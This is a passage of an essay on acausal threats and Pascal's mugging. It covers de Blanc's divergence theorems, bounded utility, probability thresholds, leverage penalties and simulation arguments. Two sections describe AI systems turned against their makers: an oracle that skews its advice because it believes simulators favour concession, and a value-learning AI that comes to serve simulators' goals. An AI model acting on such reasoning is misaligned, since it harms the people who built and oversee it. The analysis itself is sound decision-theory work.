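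No mugger speaks to the engraver, so it lacks some evidence. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, one commenter asked why refusing should make the harm more likely instead of less, and another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. The engraver has no such reason to favour one demand over its opposite, and has to rely on the prior. But it also lacks the most common reason for disbelief, which is that a man who names an enormous number to get five dollars has probably made it up.

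The engraver also has to supply the size of the harm, whereas a mugger names a number that his victim can adjust to. The engraver has no reason to stop at 10^13, because for each threatener it considers, another would do ten times as much harm and takes only slightly longer to describe. It has to add up all these harms, each multiplied by the threatener's weight in the prior, and the total depends on whether the weights shrink faster than the harms grow.

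### Why simplicity does not protect the target

The 40 bits in the running example covered the threatener's world, location, demand and targets, but not the size of the harm. If specifying 10^13 takes four more bits, the net incentive falls from 9.1 to 0.57 and the engraver should refuse. But if 20 extra bits are enough to specify a harm of 10^100, the net incentive is about 8.7 × 10^81 and the engraver should comply.

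Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, explained where a complexity penalty stops working. A being that could save 10^100 lives might well take more than 332 bits to describe, and since 2^-332 is about 10^-100, its offer would then be worth less than one life in expectation. For 10^(10^100) lives, the description would need more than 10^100 bits to have the same effect, but the number itself takes only a few symbols to write. He thought Bostrom's quintillion days were too few to show the real problem, because he would happily give a random stranger's claim to such powers a probability below one in a quintillion.

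A steeper penalty would not solve this if the penalty were still computable. Let B(n) be the largest number that any program of at most n bits prints before it stops. For any computable function f, one can write a program that stores n, calculates f(n) and prints f(n) + 1. Storing n takes only about log₂ n bits, so for large n the whole program is shorter than n bits, and B(n) must be at least f(n) + 1. B therefore eventually outgrows every computable function, and a threatener whose harm grows like B(n) can overcome any computable penalty on its n bits.

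### De Blanc's theorems

The mathematician Peter de Blanc turned this observation into a proof that expected utility can fail to exist. In de Blanc (2007), *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, an agent can enter a whole number into an unknown environment and receive another whole number, which it values by some utility function. The theorem has three conditions:

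- The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that fits its finite data.
- Each of these has a positive probability, no smaller than a positive lower limit that a computer can calculate from the program.
- The size of the utility, ignoring its sign, is always at least that of some computable function with no upper limit.

Under these conditions, the expected utility of any input the agent has not yet tried does not converge. The proof constructs hypotheses that match all the data so far and then return outputs whose utility grows at least as fast as B. The probabilities of these hypotheses have a computable lower bound, and B outgrows the reciprocal of that bound. Infinitely many terms in the sum therefore have a size of at least 1, so the sum cannot converge. For a computable utility function, expected utilities converge exactly when the function is bounded.

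*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to agents that act and observe repeatedly. The prior again gives every computable environment a positive probability with a computable lower limit. If utility has no upper limit, in a way a computer can verify, the expected utility of every policy is undefined or positive infinity. If utility has no lower limit, expected utility is undefined or negative infinity. If it has neither limit, expected utility is undefined.

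This version assumes that utility depends only on the agent's perceptions. De Blanc considered this assumption philosophically questionable, since people care about their friends and not just about perceiving them. The assumption matters for the engraver, which may never perceive its loss. De Blanc thought the argument might extend to other utility functions. The same construction seems to work for them if we also assume that each program describes a world and that a computer can calculate a lower bound on the harm there.

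A divergent sum doesn't give the engraver a reason to obey. If the only threateners were those who wanted plates, the net incentive to obey would be infinite. But if others forbid plates and threaten harms that grow equally fast, the net incentive is undefined, as it is for ordinary decisions such as what to have for lunch. Premise 3 requires the sum to be larger than what the engraver would lose by obeying, so a target with unbounded utility and a universal prior has to change something before the argument can apply.

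De Blanc listed several possible changes. An agent could consider fewer environments or have an uncomputable utility function. One such function values a sequence of perceptions by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and is unbounded but has a finite expected value. Bounding utility may be the simplest change. Most of the debate has been about bounding utility, lowering the probability of large effects, and ignoring small probabilities. The table applies each of these three proposals to a threatener with weight 2^-40 that demands a plate worth one unit.

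| Rule | Net incentive, harm of 10^13 | Net incentive, harm of 10^100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain multiplication | 9.1 | 9.1 × 10^87 |
| Probability divided by the number of people affected, each losing one unit | 9.1 × 10^-13 | 9.1 × 10^-13 |
| No harm counts for more than 10^9 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| Probabilities below one in a billion count as zero | 0 | 0 |

### Lower probabilities for larger effects

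Commenting on Yudkowsky's original post, the economist Robin Hanson suggested that people should expect little correlation between the number of people a stranger claims he can harm and the number he actually can. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* illustrates this with a mugger who can harm 20 quadrillion people. Only one of them meets him, so the chance of being that person is about one in 20 quadrillion, which cancels the size of the threat.

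Yudkowsky called this a leverage penalty and worried that it was too strong. Suppose the prior chance of affecting 10^(10^100) people is one in 10^(10^100). He estimated that a century of sensory data could favour one hypothesis over another by at most 10^(10^26) to one, so no evidence could make a claim to affect that many people believable. Even if the mugger performed an obvious miracle, the victim would have to be certain that the mugger was lying about the lives. A physicist would have to reject simple equations that fitted every astronomical observation if they implied that we could have that many descendants.

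The penalty is much milder for stakes the size of the visible universe. Yudkowsky put these stakes very roughly at 10^80 centuries of life, which might depend on the hundred billion humans who have lived so far. The penalty gives that possibility a prior probability of about 10^-68. Overcoming it takes 226 bits of evidence, and human eyes receive about a million bits per second.

Yudkowsky also found that a penalized agent may behave sensibly even when its beliefs look absurd. If the miracle is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest, the chance of saving N lives rises from 1/N to a billion divided by N. Paying then saves a billion lives in expectation, however large N is. He still found it odd to pay five dollars while practically certain that it would do no good, and said he would take such a miracle as a sign that his prior was wrong. He kept the penalty because he knew no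 better way to make the sums converge, but added a penalty for complexity. Without the complexity penalty, an offer to save N lives would add one expected life for every value of N, and the total would again be infinite.

Alex Mennen, who defends bounded utility instead, argued that nobody really believes the penalized probabilities. Suppose an agent thinks it has a one-in-a-trillion chance of seeing an obvious miracle, and that after seeing one it would give the mugger's story a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true. To be consistent, it must already give the story at least a one-in-a-quadrillion chance. Yudkowsky answered that an agent with limited computing power may revise its prior when it sees the evidence but need not do so when someone describes it. Mennen replied that an agent that has already worked out how it would respond to the evidence cannot justify this by its limited computing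 power.

Another of Mennen's objections is more damaging to the leverage penalty. Suppose there are N copies of the target, where N is enormous. A powerful being approaches exactly one of them and harms all the others if that one refuses. If this were true, any given copy would be very unlikely to be the one approached, so an agent that updates could treat being approached as evidence against the story. An updateless agent doesn't use that evidence. It chooses one policy for all its copies and weights the story by its complexity, which barely changes as N grows. The leverage penalty therefore fails to protect the kind of agent most exposed to threateners who do not exist.

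The penalty also depends on how the threatener distributes the harm. Dividing by the number of people affected helps when 10^13 people each lose one unit. If the threatener would instead destroy a single thing that the engraver values at 10^13 units, only one person is affected, so the net incentive is still 9.1. The engraver could divide by the size of the loss instead, but Hanson's reasoning does not support this, since it is not unusual to be the only person who can protect something one values.

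A prior that makes large losses unlikely simply because they are large would solve the problem mathematically. A comment on *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* makes the general point that unbounded utility is workable if extreme outcomes are improbable enough. But the target would then be choosing its beliefs to avoid an unwelcome decision. Defenders can reply that nobody can derive the preference for simple hypotheses from evidence either. However, that preference helps people predict what they observe, whereas an acausal threat produces no observations to predict.

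### Bounded utility

If no loss can count for more than M, a threatener of weight w adds at most w × M to the net incentive, however much harm it threatens. The engraver can ignore a single 40-bit threatener only if M is less than 2^40 times the cost of a plate.

That limit may be uncomfortably low. Suppose a plate takes an hour to make and the engraver values every hour of anyone's life equally. Then 2^40 hours amount to about 1.6 million lives of 80 years, and an engraver protected by the bound would have to regard losing ten million lives as hardly worse than losing two million. This problem is less serious for threateners that take more bits to describe. At 100 bits, the bound can be as high as 1.8 × 10^24 lives, far more than anyone normally has to consider.

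*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* raises another problem with a sharp limit. An immortal agent that could value at most 20 billion units of pleasure would eventually reach the limit and then have no reason to do anything, including stay alive. Someone designing an agent to relieve suffering would also have to choose a limit without knowing how large the population might become.

A utility function that flattens gradually avoids the sudden stop, but it becomes nearly insensitive to differences between very large losses. Suppose that a loss of x counts as M × x / (x + M), with M equal to 10^9. A loss of 10^12 then counts for 99.90% of M, and one of 10^13 for 99.99%. The agent would therefore prefer a 99.9% chance of losing 10^13, and otherwise losing nothing, to a certain loss of 10^12.

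Mennen thought people's preferences really are like this. He expected almost everyone to choose a certain future with 10^100 happy people over a gamble with a 10% chance of 10^102 happy people and a 90% chance of immediate extinction. The gamble has ten times the expected number of happy people, and neither the probabilities nor the ratios are extreme. He also pointed out that refusing to pay a fixed price for some tiny chance of a benefit, however large the benefit, means having bounded utility. Anyone who would refuse the mugger at every number has therefore already accepted a bound.

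The standard foundations of decision theory give some support to this view. The statistician Leonard Savage's axioms for rational preference imply that utility is bounded. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms permit unbounded utility, but they guarantee that an agent maximizes expected utility only for gambles with finitely many outcomes. A universal prior describes infinitely many threateners, so the guarantee does not cover them.

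Bounding utility also works against agents that would do harm without hoping to gain by it. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a 2025 defence of bounded utility, accepts that agents who refuse threats receive fewer of them. But some agents might simply want to mug people, and the essay admits to having no good general answer to them. With bounded utility, the target does not need to know which kind of agent it faces.

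A bound cannot justify ignoring a probable threat. The engraver gave the simulators 1% credence, so refusing them would have required a bound below 100 units.

### Ignoring small probabilities

An agent could instead treat any probability below some threshold as zero. With a threshold of one in a billion, the engraver ignores the plate threatener, however much harm it threatens. The engraver also ignores the simulators under Soares's odds of 2.6 × 10^-11.

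The rule's results depend on how the agent divides up outcomes. An agent could divide a one-in-a-thousand risk of fire into a billion possibilities, each specifying when and where the fire starts, with an average probability of one in a trillion. If it applies the rule to each one separately, it will ignore them all and not buy an extinguisher. Threats have the same ambiguity, because the probability of a single threatener may be below the threshold while the combined probability of all the threateners who would accept the same plate is above it.

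A more careful rule ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores the worst ones until their combined probability reaches the threshold. Splitting the fire into more detailed outcomes then makes no difference. The engraver can ignore the threateners as long as their total weight is small enough, so it needs to estimate that total.

Sequences of choices cause problems for either rule. *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging* describes someone who ignores probabilities of one in 20 or less. A friend offers a game with a 20-sided die, in which this person wins a penny on any roll from 1 to 19 and loses everything on a 20. This person ignores the one-in-20 chance of loss, so the game looks like a sure gain. After 20 rolls, the chance of having lost everything is about 64%. Lowering the threshold doesn't prevent this, because the friend can use a die with more sides and play for longer.

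The agent can avoid this by applying its threshold to the whole sequence of rolls. But then whether it should accept any one roll depends on how many others it expects to make, and perhaps on what other agents like it will do. If a trillion engravers who reason alike each face an independent threat of weight 2^-40, each can ignore its own threat, even though there is about a 60% chance that at least one of the threats is real.

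### Beckstead and Thomas's dilemma

The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed that replacing expected utility with another theory doesn't remove the difficulty. In their story, a dying person receives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He then keeps making offers, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each exchange looks good, but after 50,000 of them the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

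There are three ways to respond. On a *reckless* theory, one should accept the final ticket, because a large enough benefit can make up for any drop in probability. On a *timid* theory, one should reject some exchange along the way, giving up an enormously larger benefit to avoid a tiny additional risk. The third is to deny that "better than" is transitive, so that each ticket can be better than the one before while the last is worse than the first.

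Bounded utility and probability thresholds both lead to timid choices. The leverage penalty gives an agent, at most, a reason to think it will never hold such a ticket. The penalty does not resolve the dilemma, because the probabilities are fixed as part of the story.

The same argument works with losses. Suppose we start with a certain loss of one unit, the cost of a plate, and repeatedly multiply the loss by ten while lowering its probability by 0.1%. After about 27,700 steps, the probability is about 2^-40 and the loss is 10^27,700. If every step makes things worse, and "worse than" is transitive, the engraver should make the plate to avoid the final gamble. The argument is much less compelling for the running example, where the loss is only 10^13. To reach that loss in the same number of steps, the loss grows by about 0.11% each time its probability falls by 0.1%, and a cautious engraver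 could easily deny that such a step makes things worse. The dilemma therefore supports premise 3 only as the claim that some harm is large enough, and leaves open whether 10^13 is.

### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson accepts the reckless option, which he calls fanaticism. His main arguments concern things the agent's choice cannot affect. Suppose an agent rejects fanaticism and prefers a modest certain benefit to a tiny chance of an enormous one. It is also unsure how much value the world contains elsewhere, for example how well life went in ancient Egypt. If that uncertainty is wide enough, the long shot gives the agent at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some. It is hard to deny that the agent should then take the long shot. So an agent that rejects fanaticism may have to study ancient Egypt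 before it can decide, even though it cannot change what happened there.

Wilkinson adds that such an agent may choose the long shot before doing its research, even though it knows it would choose the certain benefit whatever the research revealed. These arguments apply especially strongly to the engraver, who knows nothing about what unreachable regions contain.

The philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell has replied that the general principles behind such arguments are inconsistent with fanaticism too, as the St. Petersburg game shows. In this game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays 2^n units if this happens on toss n. Each possible n adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite, but every actual payout is finite. An agent that maximizes unbounded expected utility will therefore pay a unit to exchange any payout for a fresh game. It knows before the first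 game that it will want to do this whatever happens, and it can lose a unit every time. Wilkinson found the same kind of conflict between present and future preferences in his opponents. Restricting the principles to gambles with finitely many outcomes can rescue versions of the argument, but an agent with a universal prior never faces such simple gambles.

Another response is for the agent to allow for mistakes in its expected utilities. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue by having a friend give Pascal this advice, and the two discuss how far it would help him avoid future muggings. Allowing for mistakes may instead make the engraver more vulnerable to threats. Suppose it thinks the threatener's description is equally likely to be 30 or 50 bits long. The average length is still 40 bits, but the average weight is now about 2^-31, and the net incentive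 rises from 9.1 to about 4,700. This is because a description 10 bits shorter than average raises the weight far more than one 10 bits longer lowers it.

The problem also arises without fantastic claims. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a mugger in a pub asks for a pint, relying on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action affects it. A target who dismisses only claims about magic or other universes would still have to decide how to respond to him.

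### When low weight is enough

With bounded utility, the target can dismiss a demand whenever the total weight of the threateners behind it is less than the utility lost by obeying divided by the bound. For a plate worth one unit and a bound of 10^9, that means a total weight below one in a billion. This holds for any harm they might threaten, whatever their motives. Bounded utility requires the target to accept some timid choices, but this seems acceptable because the alternative with a universal prior is that expected utilities are undefined.

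A target with unbounded utility needs the weights of threateners to fall faster than the harms grow, and fast enough to keep the total expected harm below what it would lose by obeying. The universal prior doesn't guarantee this for any unbounded computable utility function, so the target would need a separate reason to think that large harms are unlikely. Hanson's reason applies only to harms spread over many people, and only for agents who update on who they are. Ignoring probabilities below a threshold would also be enough, if the target applied the threshold to all the relevant threateners together and to its choices as a whole.

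## Measure as probability and measure as importance

Multiplying a harm of 10^13 by a weight of 2^-40 gives 9.1 whether the weight is a probability, an amount of existence or a degree of concern. But the interpretation affects which replies to the threat are available.

### Three readings of a low weight

| Reading | What a weight of 2^-40 describes | What the 9.1 units are |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | The chance that the engraver is in the threatener's world | An average over outcomes, nearly all of them harmless |
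| Amount of existence | The threatener's world as a share of everything real | A harm that certainly happens, scaled down because so little of that world exists |
| Importance | How much the engraver cares about that world, as a share of all its concern | How bad the harm is by the engraver's own standards |

The threat is a gamble only if measure is a probability. On that reading, a target that ignores chances below one in a billion can ignore the plate threatener. If measure is an amount of existence, the threatener is real and does the harm, so there is no small chance to ignore. Bounded utility still helps if the bound applies to the harm before it is weighted by measure. If measure is importance, an engraver that finds the threat too remote to worry about should conclude that it gave the threatener's world too much weight.

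The readings also respond differently to evidence. When the engraver learns that it is not in the threatener's world, its chance of being there drops to zero, but the amount of that world stays the same, and the engraver can care about it as much as before. This is partly why Dai, in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, thought the importance reading suits updateless decision theory, with ordinary updating as an approximation that works in most situations.

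An older example from Dai (2001), in *relevance of the real measure*, separates existence from importance. In it, only two universes are possible, A with measure 0.9 and B with measure 0.1. They have the same history until an experiment comes out one way in A and the other way in B. Before the experiment, someone offers you an even bet of $10 on A's outcome. The standard answer is to accept, because A's greater measure makes the bet worth 0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $10 = $8. Dai questioned whether that settles the matter. If both universes exist, one bettor gains $10 and the other loses $10, and somebody who cared 20 times as much about each unit of existence in B as in A would refuse.

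It is hard to see what could count as evidence about how much something exists. In the discussion under Matolcsi's *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case*, a commenter pointed out that nothing in a brain records how much measure it has. If measure depends on description length, people can also change it in odd ways. Matolcsi quotes a friend's remark that creating the hottest object in the known universe must have benefited our souls, since it made people near it easier to locate. A threatener could likewise make a harm count for more by inflicting it next to a conspicuous landmark. If measure is importance, the engraver can decline to care more about things near landmarks.

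That freedom has a drawback, because if weights are only degrees of concern, people with different weights seem to want different things, and none of them can be mistaken. *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs* accepts the importance reading but argues that this conclusion does not follow from it.

### Counting the same factor twice

Suppose the engraver reads 2^-40 as a probability, and then also decides to care only 2^-40 as much about a world that takes that many bits to describe. The harm is now discounted by a factor of 2^-80, so the net incentive falls from 9.1 to about 8 × 10^-12 and the threat looks harmless. But the engraver has discounted the harm twice for the same reason, the 40 bits in the threatener's description.

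Two discounts are fine if they have separate grounds. An engraver that cares half as much about distant regions as about nearby ones may halve the net incentive to about 4.5, because that preference does not depend on whether the threatener is there.

The mistake is easy to make when a target has copies. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, compares helping others in the near term with trying to influence the distant future. In his simplest example there is one real Earth and three simulated ones, and the average civilization's future contains 6.5 times as much experience as the near term on Earth. The simulations stop early, so only the real Earth has a distant future. Leaving aside how hard the future is to influence, one can compare the two aims in either of these ways:

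- An altruist who thinks of herself as a single person has a 1/4 chance of being on the real Earth. Working for the distant future is then worth 1/4 × 6.5, or about 1.6 times as much as helping now.
- An altruist who thinks of herself as all four copies helps four Earths by acting for the near term and one by acting for the distant future. The ratio is 6.5/4, which is again about 1.6.

If she used the 1/4 chance and also counted near-term benefits on all four Earths, the ratio would be about 0.4, and she would wrongly conclude that helping now was better.

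Double counting can also inflate a weight. Suppose an agent thinks a mathematical claim is equally likely to be true or false, and then a calculator that is right 99% of the time shows that the claim is true. Somebody offers a bet that wins $1 if the claim is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. At 99% confidence, the bet loses about $9 on average. Suppose also that 10,000 copies of the agent each have such a calculator. If the claim is true, about 9,900 copies see the same answer and bet the same way, but if it is false, only about 100 do. An agent that keeps its 99% confidence and also adds up the copies' results gets 0.99 × $9,900 − 0.01 × $100,000, a gain of about $8,800. It accepts a losing bet because it has used the calculator's answer twice, once to form its confidence and once to count its copies.

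A target can exaggerate a simulator's threat in the same way. It may think it is probably simulated because a trillion simulated copies of it exist. If it then multiplies the harm by a trillion because every copy would suffer, it counts the copies twice.

### Betting as if in a base world

Probability and importance can differ enormously for simulations. In a story by Matolcsi, a government in a territorial dispute asks an AI oracle to predict whether the president would approve of each option, fighting or conceding, ten years later. Fighting is the better choice by ordinary reasoning, but the oracle calculates that it is probably in a simulation whose makers favour concession. It therefore predicts approval only for conceding, and the government in the base world gives up territory for no good reason.

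Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was asking for the probability of an observation instead of an expected value. A decision in a simulation that takes little compute affects only what the simulators have allotted to that simulation, while the same decision in a base world may affect a large part of a universe.

He applies this to his own life. He believes he is probably in a simulation whenever he writes about simulations, and quite possibly in one that will soon stop. Yet he would turn down a $100 bet that he is about to see a sign of this, because money is worthless in a simulation that stops and valuable in a base world. He writes, "I bet as if I was living in base reality", with fairly small adjustments for simulations in which his actions have influence. Tomasik quotes a similar thought from Michael Vassar, that if you think you are Napoleon, you should act like him even if everyone else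 who thinks they are Napoleon is in a mental institution, because your actions matter a great deal if you are right.

Suppose a target thinks it has a 0.999 chance of being in a simulation, where it would lose 1 unit by refusing a demand, and a 0.001 chance of being in a base world, where it would lose 10^9 units by obeying. The expected loss is about 1 unit from refusing and 1,000,000 units from obeying. The target should therefore refuse, even though it is almost certain that refusing will hurt it. The simulators would have to threaten a harm of slightly more than a million units to change its mind.

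A commenter in an earlier forum discussion made the same point more generally. Hypotheses under which a lot depends on the choice outweigh hypotheses under which little does, even when the latter are much more probable. Any agent that multiplies probabilities by utilities will reach this result, whether or not it uses updateless decision theory.

The argument does not help the engraver, because a plate means a loss of only one unit in the base world too. Refusing the simulators to whom the engraver gave 1% credence carried an expected loss of 10, and the base world could add at most one unit in favor of refusing. The argument protects a target only if the target would lose a lot in the base world by obeying. Since simulators would concentrate on important decisions, the argument often gives the most protection to the targets they would choose first.

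### Simulators with large resources

Simulators need not keep the stakes low. Matolcsi acknowledges that a civilization that controls a huge universe could run very large simulations, or reward simulated people outside the simulation. He replies that making the right decision in that huge universe matters even more, and that base worlds contain more overall than simulations do.

That may be true of base worlds as a whole, but it is not enough to protect a particular target. The target can affect the outcome in the huge universe only if something there makes an important decision the same way the target does. If the target's own base world is small and the simulators' universe contains nobody like it, the larger stakes there are no reason to refuse. Suppose the simulators in the example control 10^15 units of what the target values and threaten 10^7 of them. That is a hundred-millionth of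 what they control, but it raises the expected loss from refusing to about 10^7 units, ten times the expected loss from obeying.

In the discussion under his essay, Matolcsi accepted that such simulators should have influence. He said that copying somebody into a tiny simulation should not sway them, but that a large simulation or a promise about the outside world is a "fair deal" that they should take into account. He had offers in mind, but a threat of the same size affects the calculation equally, and its target has no reason to call it fair.

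Tomasik found another limit on the base world's advantage. If a civilization's future is ten times larger, its decisions now matter ten times more, but it can also run ten times as many simulations of people making those decisions. In the example, the base-world stakes would rise from 10^9 to 10^10 while the chance of being in the base world fell from 0.001 to about 0.0001, so the product would still be about 1,000,000.

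His formula for how much more an altruist achieves by working for the distant future than by helping now is

T × D / (E/N + F)

Here N is the amount of experience in an average civilization's future, and E is the amount on Earth in the next century or two. T is how much more it matters to influence a unit of future experience, which may be more intense and easier to control. D is a discount for the difficulty of influencing the future at all. F is the share of future experience that consists of simulations of civilizations about to expand into space, leaving out simulations of only one or a few people.

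Tomasik thinks that E/N may be below 10^-30. If nobody ran such simulations, F would be zero, and his rough guesses of 10^4 for T and 10^-3 for D would make the ratio at least 10^31. With his guess of one in a million for F, the ratio is about 10^7. Working for the distant future still does ten million times as much good, so a threat to undo what an altruist could achieve within the simulations would not justify giving up what the altruist could achieve in the base world. But enlarging the future no longer increases the advantage, and Tomasik considers his inputs too uncertain to settle the question. He also notes that even a 1% or 0.01% chance of such simulations is enough to reduce the ratio greatly.

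### Targets that care about their own future

A self-interested target has much less reason to bet as if it were in a base world. Most of the 10^9 units at stake there may belong to other people, whom it does not care about. If it thinks it is probably simulated, it expects to experience mostly what happens to simulated copies. Tomasik quotes Robin Hanson's conclusion that people who might be in a short simulation should care less about the future and "live more for today". A target that followed this advice would take a threat of near-term harm very seriously.

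How seriously an agent takes such a threat depends on how it values repeated experiences. Matolcsi's *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026) shows this with the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget each waking. If she bets on heads at every waking, she breaks even on average when each bet wins $2 on heads and loses $1 on tails, because she loses twice when the coin lands tails. Judged by these odds, her probability of heads is 1/3.

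Now suppose the prize is a piece of chocolate. At each waking, Beauty can choose to receive a piece if the coin landed heads, or to receive one with some independent chance p. If two identical pieces are twice as good as one, even when she forgets both, she is indifferent when p is 1/3. If the second piece adds nothing, only the chance of at least one piece matters. Choosing heads gives her a chance of 1/2, and the alternative gives ½p + ½(1 − (1 − p)²), so she is indifferent when p is about 0.382. Matolcsi's intuition is that the second piece adds some value but less than the first, so he would be indifferent at some p between 1/3 and 0.382.

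With many copies, the difference is much larger. Suppose a target has 999 simulated copies, each of which will lose one unit if it refuses. If the target obeys, the original will lose 10 units later in life, after all the simulations have ended. If every copy's experience counts separately, the total loss is 999 units from refusing and 10 from obeying, so the target should obey. If identical experiences count only once, the loss from refusing is one unit, so the target should refuse.

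Matolcsi admits he has no good answer for selfish people. He suspects that caring only about "this me", and not about identical copies, may be incoherent, although one can coherently care more about beings who are more like oneself. His best guess is that a selfish person should help humanity keep control of its future, secure a share of the resulting wealth, and perhaps use it to run happy simulations of their earlier self. This would restore the importance of the base world, because the original could eventually create more good experiences for copies of itself than the simulators could take away. This plan works only for a target that expects to become rich enough and regards those later simulations as part of its own life.

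### Targets that are still learning what they value

Another kind of target, an AI system that has to infer its goals by observing the people who built it, might bet as if it were in a base world and still do what the simulators want. Simulators could run copies of the system among people who resemble its makers but turn out to want what the simulators want. If the system thinks it is probably one of these copies, it will expect to discover that it should serve the simulators' goals.

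Suppose the system gives a probability of 0.999 to the simulators' standards being the ones it should follow, and 0.001 to its makers' standards. An action in the base world would gain 10^9 units by the simulators' standards and lose 10^9 by its makers'. The expected gain is 0.999 × 10^9 − 0.001 × 10^9, or 998 million units, so the system rates the action highly. Attending only to the base world does not prevent this, because the simulators have changed what the system tries to achieve there.

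One reply is that simulators can tamper only with the copies they run, so a system in the base world that disregarded simulations while learning its goals would still learn the right ones. But its designers would have to define which hypotheses involve simulators, and that seems difficult. They would also have to be sure that its makers did not really care about anything in the simulators' world.

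A second suggestion is that the system should be updateless about the world but update on what it learns about its goals. It would choose policies from its prior, but once it learned whose goals it served, it would stop giving weight to anyone else's. However, caring a million times less about a world has the same effect on every choice as thinking it a million times less likely, so the system's behaviour doesn't determine which of its weights are beliefs and which are goals. On the importance reading, all of them are goals, so the proposal needs some other way to decide which ones evidence should change.

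### Dai's revised weighting

In 2010, Dai suggested that people think of themselves as all their copies at once and decide for all of them, rather than ask how likely they were to be in a simulation. Someone who thought the copy in the base world had the most far-reaching influence could then act mostly as if that copy were the only one. This view has since become common on Less Wrong.

About 15 years later, Dai wrote that he had come to regard influence through simulations and influence through base worlds as about equally important. He gave four reasons:

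- There are probably universes with vastly more computing power than ours, so more simulations may contain him than he had thought.
- Simulators could have many motives besides an interest in their ancestors, including acausal trade, curiosity about aliens, scientific research, a search for philosophical ideas, entertainment and altruism.
- He has been fortunate in ways that seem more likely if he is in a simulation.
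- Civilization is handling the development of AI badly, so efforts to influence the base world are worth less.

He now writes partly for possible simulators, hoping that some will find his ideas useful even if people here ignore them. When someone asked why he believed in the more powerful universes, he agreed that such things were very hard to reason about and called the estimate his best guess.

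The first three reasons give simulations more weight, while the fourth lowers the stakes in the base world. The fourth is the easiest to assess but applies the least widely, since a civilization that was doing well would have no such reason to discount its base world. Even if simulations and the base world were equally important, threateners would have less than half the influence, because most of the motives Dai lists, such as curiosity and entertainment, would not lead a simulator to demand anything. If one simulation in a thousand involved a threat and the stakes were similar in all of them, threats would account for about a two-thousandth of the total importance. A target could still refuse demands for large sacrifices, but it might have reason to obey demands for very small ones.

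### Which targets a low weight protects

A target is safest if it knows its values, cares about total consequences and would lose a great deal in a base world by obeying. Simulators must then offset those losses with large stakes of their own, which they can't do through numbers alone. The engraver lacks this protection because its plate is worth so little that it can refuse only if the weighted harm is less than one unit. It gets the same answer from any of the three readings, as long as it uses only one. For a selfish target, or one still learning its values, high stakes in the base world may give no protection.

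Under the importance reading, a target cannot escape a threat just by deciding to stop caring about worlds that contain threateners. In the discussion under *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, one participant asked why, if the weights were up to him, he shouldn't care only about worlds where everything went his way. The reply was that he presumably did care about the others, and had no more reason to change this than to rewrite his utility function so that everything had infinite utility. Somebody who really cared only about the lucky worlds would put all their money into lottery tickets. The engraver can keep its metal if its values already give the threatener's world almost no weight. Otherwise, deciding to care less because of the threat would leave its values unchanged and make its description of them less accurate.

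## Threats and counter-threats that cancel out

If one possible agent would do harm unless the engraver makes a plate, another would do harm if the engraver makes it. Premise 4 denies that such demands cancel. Many people dismiss acausal threats because they think this premise is obviously false. Critics of Pascal's wager have made the same objection since the eighteenth century.

### The many-gods objection

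Pascal assumed that if God exists, he rewards people who believe in him. The French philosopher Denis Diderot answered that an imam could argue the same way for Islam. Alan Hájek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, credits Diderot with starting the "flourishing industry" of the many-gods objection.

Diderot's remark shows that the wager does not favour Christianity, but it does not help non-believers. Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, considers two possible gods, one who saves only Christians and one who saves only Muslims. Christians and Muslims each have some chance of an infinite reward, and non-believers have none. A non-believer should therefore pick one of the religions, even without knowing which is right. To defend unbelief, the objection needs a god who saves only non-believers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* calls one such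 god the Professor's God, who rewards people for remaining sceptical when they lack evidence and punishes those who adopt a belief out of self-interest.

The same is true of threats. A threatener that wants something other than plates does not affect the case for making one, just as the threateners who each wanted a different six-digit string had no effect. That case weakens only if some agent would punish the engraver for making the plate or reward the engraver for refusing. Imagining many other threateners is therefore not enough to weaken it.

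The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* adds two conditions. A rival god must also offer an infinite reward, which probably rules out Odin. The gods' requirements must also conflict, since there is no difficulty if one belief would satisfy them all. Likewise, a counter-threatener must threaten enough harm to matter, and its demands must conflict with the original threatener's. If one agent demands a plate and another forbids copper plates, the engraver can satisfy both by using steel.

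Pascal's defenders have tried to exclude rival gods by considering only "genuine options", such as the gods of established religions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this is hard to distinguish from prejudice, and that ignoring an unlikely possibility seems irrational when the stakes are high enough. The defence is even less useful for acausal threats, because the plate threatener has no tradition behind it either, and a rule that excluded strange counter-threateners would exclude it too.

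Another defence holds that choosing any god is better than choosing none, just as Buridan's ass would do better to eat either of two equally good piles of hay than to starve between them. But the philosopher Michael Martin described a "perverse master" who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who do not. A similar threatener might punish anyone who obeys any acausal threat, so a target could not avoid punishment by picking a demand at random.

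### How nearly equal the two sides must be

Some critics of the wager think that a god who favours sceptics defeats it if that god has any chance of existing, because belief and unbelief then both have infinite expected value if the rewards are infinite. Duncan rejects this reasoning with an example. One ball is drawn from an urn holding one white ball and 999,999 black ones. One free lottery ticket wins if the ball is black, and another wins if it is white. With an infinite prize, both tickets have infinite expected value, but nobody should be indifferent between them.

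Duncan therefore represents salvation by an arbitrarily large finite number, H. Let p be the probability of the god who favours Christians and q the probability of the god who favours sceptics. Christian belief is then better than unbelief only if

p − q > f / H

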